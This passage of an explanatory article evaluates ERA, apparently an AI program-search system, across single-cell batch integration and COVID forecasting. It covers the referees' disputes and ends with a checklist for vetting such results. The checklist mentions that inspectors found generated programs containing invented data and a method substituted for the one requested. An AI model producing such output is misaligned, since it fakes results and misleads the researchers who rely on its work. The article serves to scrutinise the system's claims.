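Of ERA's 87 methods, 40 beat every method on the public leaderboard, and the best, its version of BBKNN, scored 14% higher than the top published method. The original BBKNN looks for similar cells in a compressed version of the raw measurements. ERA's version runs ComBat first and compresses the corrected data, then finds up to ten neighbours per batch for each cell and keeps the 50 closest overall. The model added the ComBat step at program 429, so a search limited to 400 programs would not have found it. On the test data, ERA's version equalled or beat the published BBKNN on all six datasets and on 11 of the 13 metrics.

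The 14% still includes a little selection luck. The team chose each method's program without the test data, but they used test scores to identify BBKNN as the best of 87 methods. With 1.7 million cells, each score is precise for these six datasets, but the methods might rank differently on a seventh. The team could have avoided this selection luck by choosing one method on the validation sample and reporting only its test score.

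### COVID forecasts

For hospital admissions, Aygün and colleagues ran 14 searches across the 2024–25 season, each starting two weeks after the previous one. Each search used six weeks of data to score programs and pick a winner, then tested the winner on the next three weeks. This imitates a forecaster who updates the method every two weeks using only past data.

| Forecast | Average error, whole season | Average error, 5–19 April 2025 |
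|---|---|---|
| Official ensemble of the teams' forecasts | 29 | 12.85 |
| ERA, new search every two weeks | 26 | 14.39 |
| Best merged method | not run | 11.63 |

ERA's error was about 10% lower than the ensemble's over the season but 12% higher in the April window. When Referee 7 asked why, the authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that they had picked the window "blindly" and that it happened to fall in a poor period for their forecasts.

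The referee also asked whether the validation data had suggested that the merged method would win in April. It had ranked second on the preceding six weeks. That is reassuring, because its April error of 11.63 is the lowest of several dozen test results and so partly reflects luck. It would be better to report the April error of the method that ranked first in validation, since a forecaster in March would have chosen that one. Ten of the 26 merged methods beat the ensemble in April, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky program, but all ten were tested on the same three weeks of the same epidemic.

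The season-long comparison also favours ERA because Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the competing teams had to forecast from early counts that health agencies later revised. It is unknown how much of the three-point lead comes from the cleaner data. The published list of splits includes validation weeks as late as 10 May, so at least the last search must have used a newer version of the data.

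Forecasting a season as it happens would remove the problem. In February 2026 the authors told Referee 7 that they were running a follow-up over the whole 2025–26 season for flu, COVID and RSV (a common respiratory virus), with one fixed program per disease.

### What the referees disputed

A held-out test protects against luck, but it can't show that the score measures the right thing. Referee 9 said that batch integration is a preparatory step that doesn't itself lead to biological insight. The referee also doubted the benchmark's cell-type labels. Those doubts apply to all six test datasets, so a larger test of the same kind wouldn't settle them. Settling them would take different evidence, such as samples that laboratories deliberately measured on two machines, where the correct answer is that nothing differs.

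Referee 9 also found the gains minimal for most of the winning methods and modest for the best, and wanted a completely different approach rather than a combination of known ones. The *Peer Review File* contains no reply to this referee, but the replies to other referees list the merging of methods among the paper's main contributions. Both positions are reasonable. A better program is just as useful when it is built from known parts, and the 14% gain is large for a benchmark on which existing methods had been competing. But using known parts weakens the claim that the system invents new methods, as does the integration result, which uses an old summation method.

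Referee 1 objected that the general forecasting result compared ERA with a leaderboard from 18 May 2025, although stronger entries had appeared since, and did not measure how well the methods estimate uncertainty. The authors replied that a fixed date gave them a stable comparison, because the benchmark's organisers had corrected the data and scoring in July and changed the categories in August. They also argued that a newer Gemini model might have seen the test data or published solutions during its training, so a rerun could measure memory instead of search. They added that an uncertainty score would have required a new search, and that the two kinds of score rank the current entries almost identically.

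The referee did not accept any of this as grounds for calling the program "state-of-the-art", and the phrase was removed from that part of the abstract. The point about memorization is good, but it applies to every program search on a public benchmark. The safest test data are those that had not been published before the model's training ended.

The longest argument was over whether the paper shows scientific discovery. Referee 1 pointed out that five of the six tasks are prediction problems, and concluded that the paper shows skill at engineering and optimisation "rather than genuine scientific discovery". The authors responded by adding a short section on two later uses of the system, the cosmic-string formula and the simulated zebrafish circuits. The referee replied that papers that hadn't been peer reviewed couldn't support such a broad claim, and recommended rejection.

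Aygün and colleagues credited their system with "superhuman performance" in the preprint, but changed this to "expert-level" in the *Nature* version. They also said that much of science lies in "getting to the question", which their system doesn't do by itself. The held-out results support this narrower position. A program can forecast admissions well without explaining why people fall ill, and none of the three tests in this section checks an explanation.

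Referees also doubted that outsiders could repeat the searches. Referee 6 complained that the released code was a generic tree search that lacked the prompts, sandbox and scoring code used in the experiments, but Referee 4's team found the basic example easy to run. Google has published the best programs for all six tasks, so other researchers can repeat the final tests even if they can't reproduce the searches.

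### A checklist for accepting a result

Of the three ERA results, only the single-cell one comes with published evidence on all five of these checks.

1. **Test the finished program once on held-out data.** Report the number of test cases as well as the score, and keep related cases on the same side of the split. If the test data are public and older than the model, look for newer ones.

2. **Repeat the whole search.** Run it at least three times, use validation data to choose among the winners, and publish every run's test score. With ERA's run-to-run variation of around 5%, a 14% lead is safe, but a 2% lead from a single search could disappear in the next one.

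3. **Read the code.** Look for invented inputs, answers written into the program, steps that never run, and methods other than the one the prompt asked for. ERA's inspectors found invented data and a substituted method this way. The authors told Referee 5 that reading takes time, though far less than creating such methods would. It also helps to describe the method in a few sentences and have a second agent rebuild it without the validation data. If the rebuilt program does much worse, the gain may depend on details that won't carry over.

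4. **Remove the key change.** Take the step that seems to explain the gain out of the winning program, and add it to the old method, as Aygün and colleagues did with the ComBat step.

5. **Compare with tuned originals.** Published methods usually run with default settings, while the winner has had hundreds of attempts at the same kind of data. Give the original a similar number of trials on the same validation data. The ERA team gave the originals far fewer trials than its own searches had, and one tuned original, mnnCorrect, ran out of memory on all six test datasets. For that method, the comparison shows that ERA's version can handle large data, but it can't show which of the two corrects the data better.
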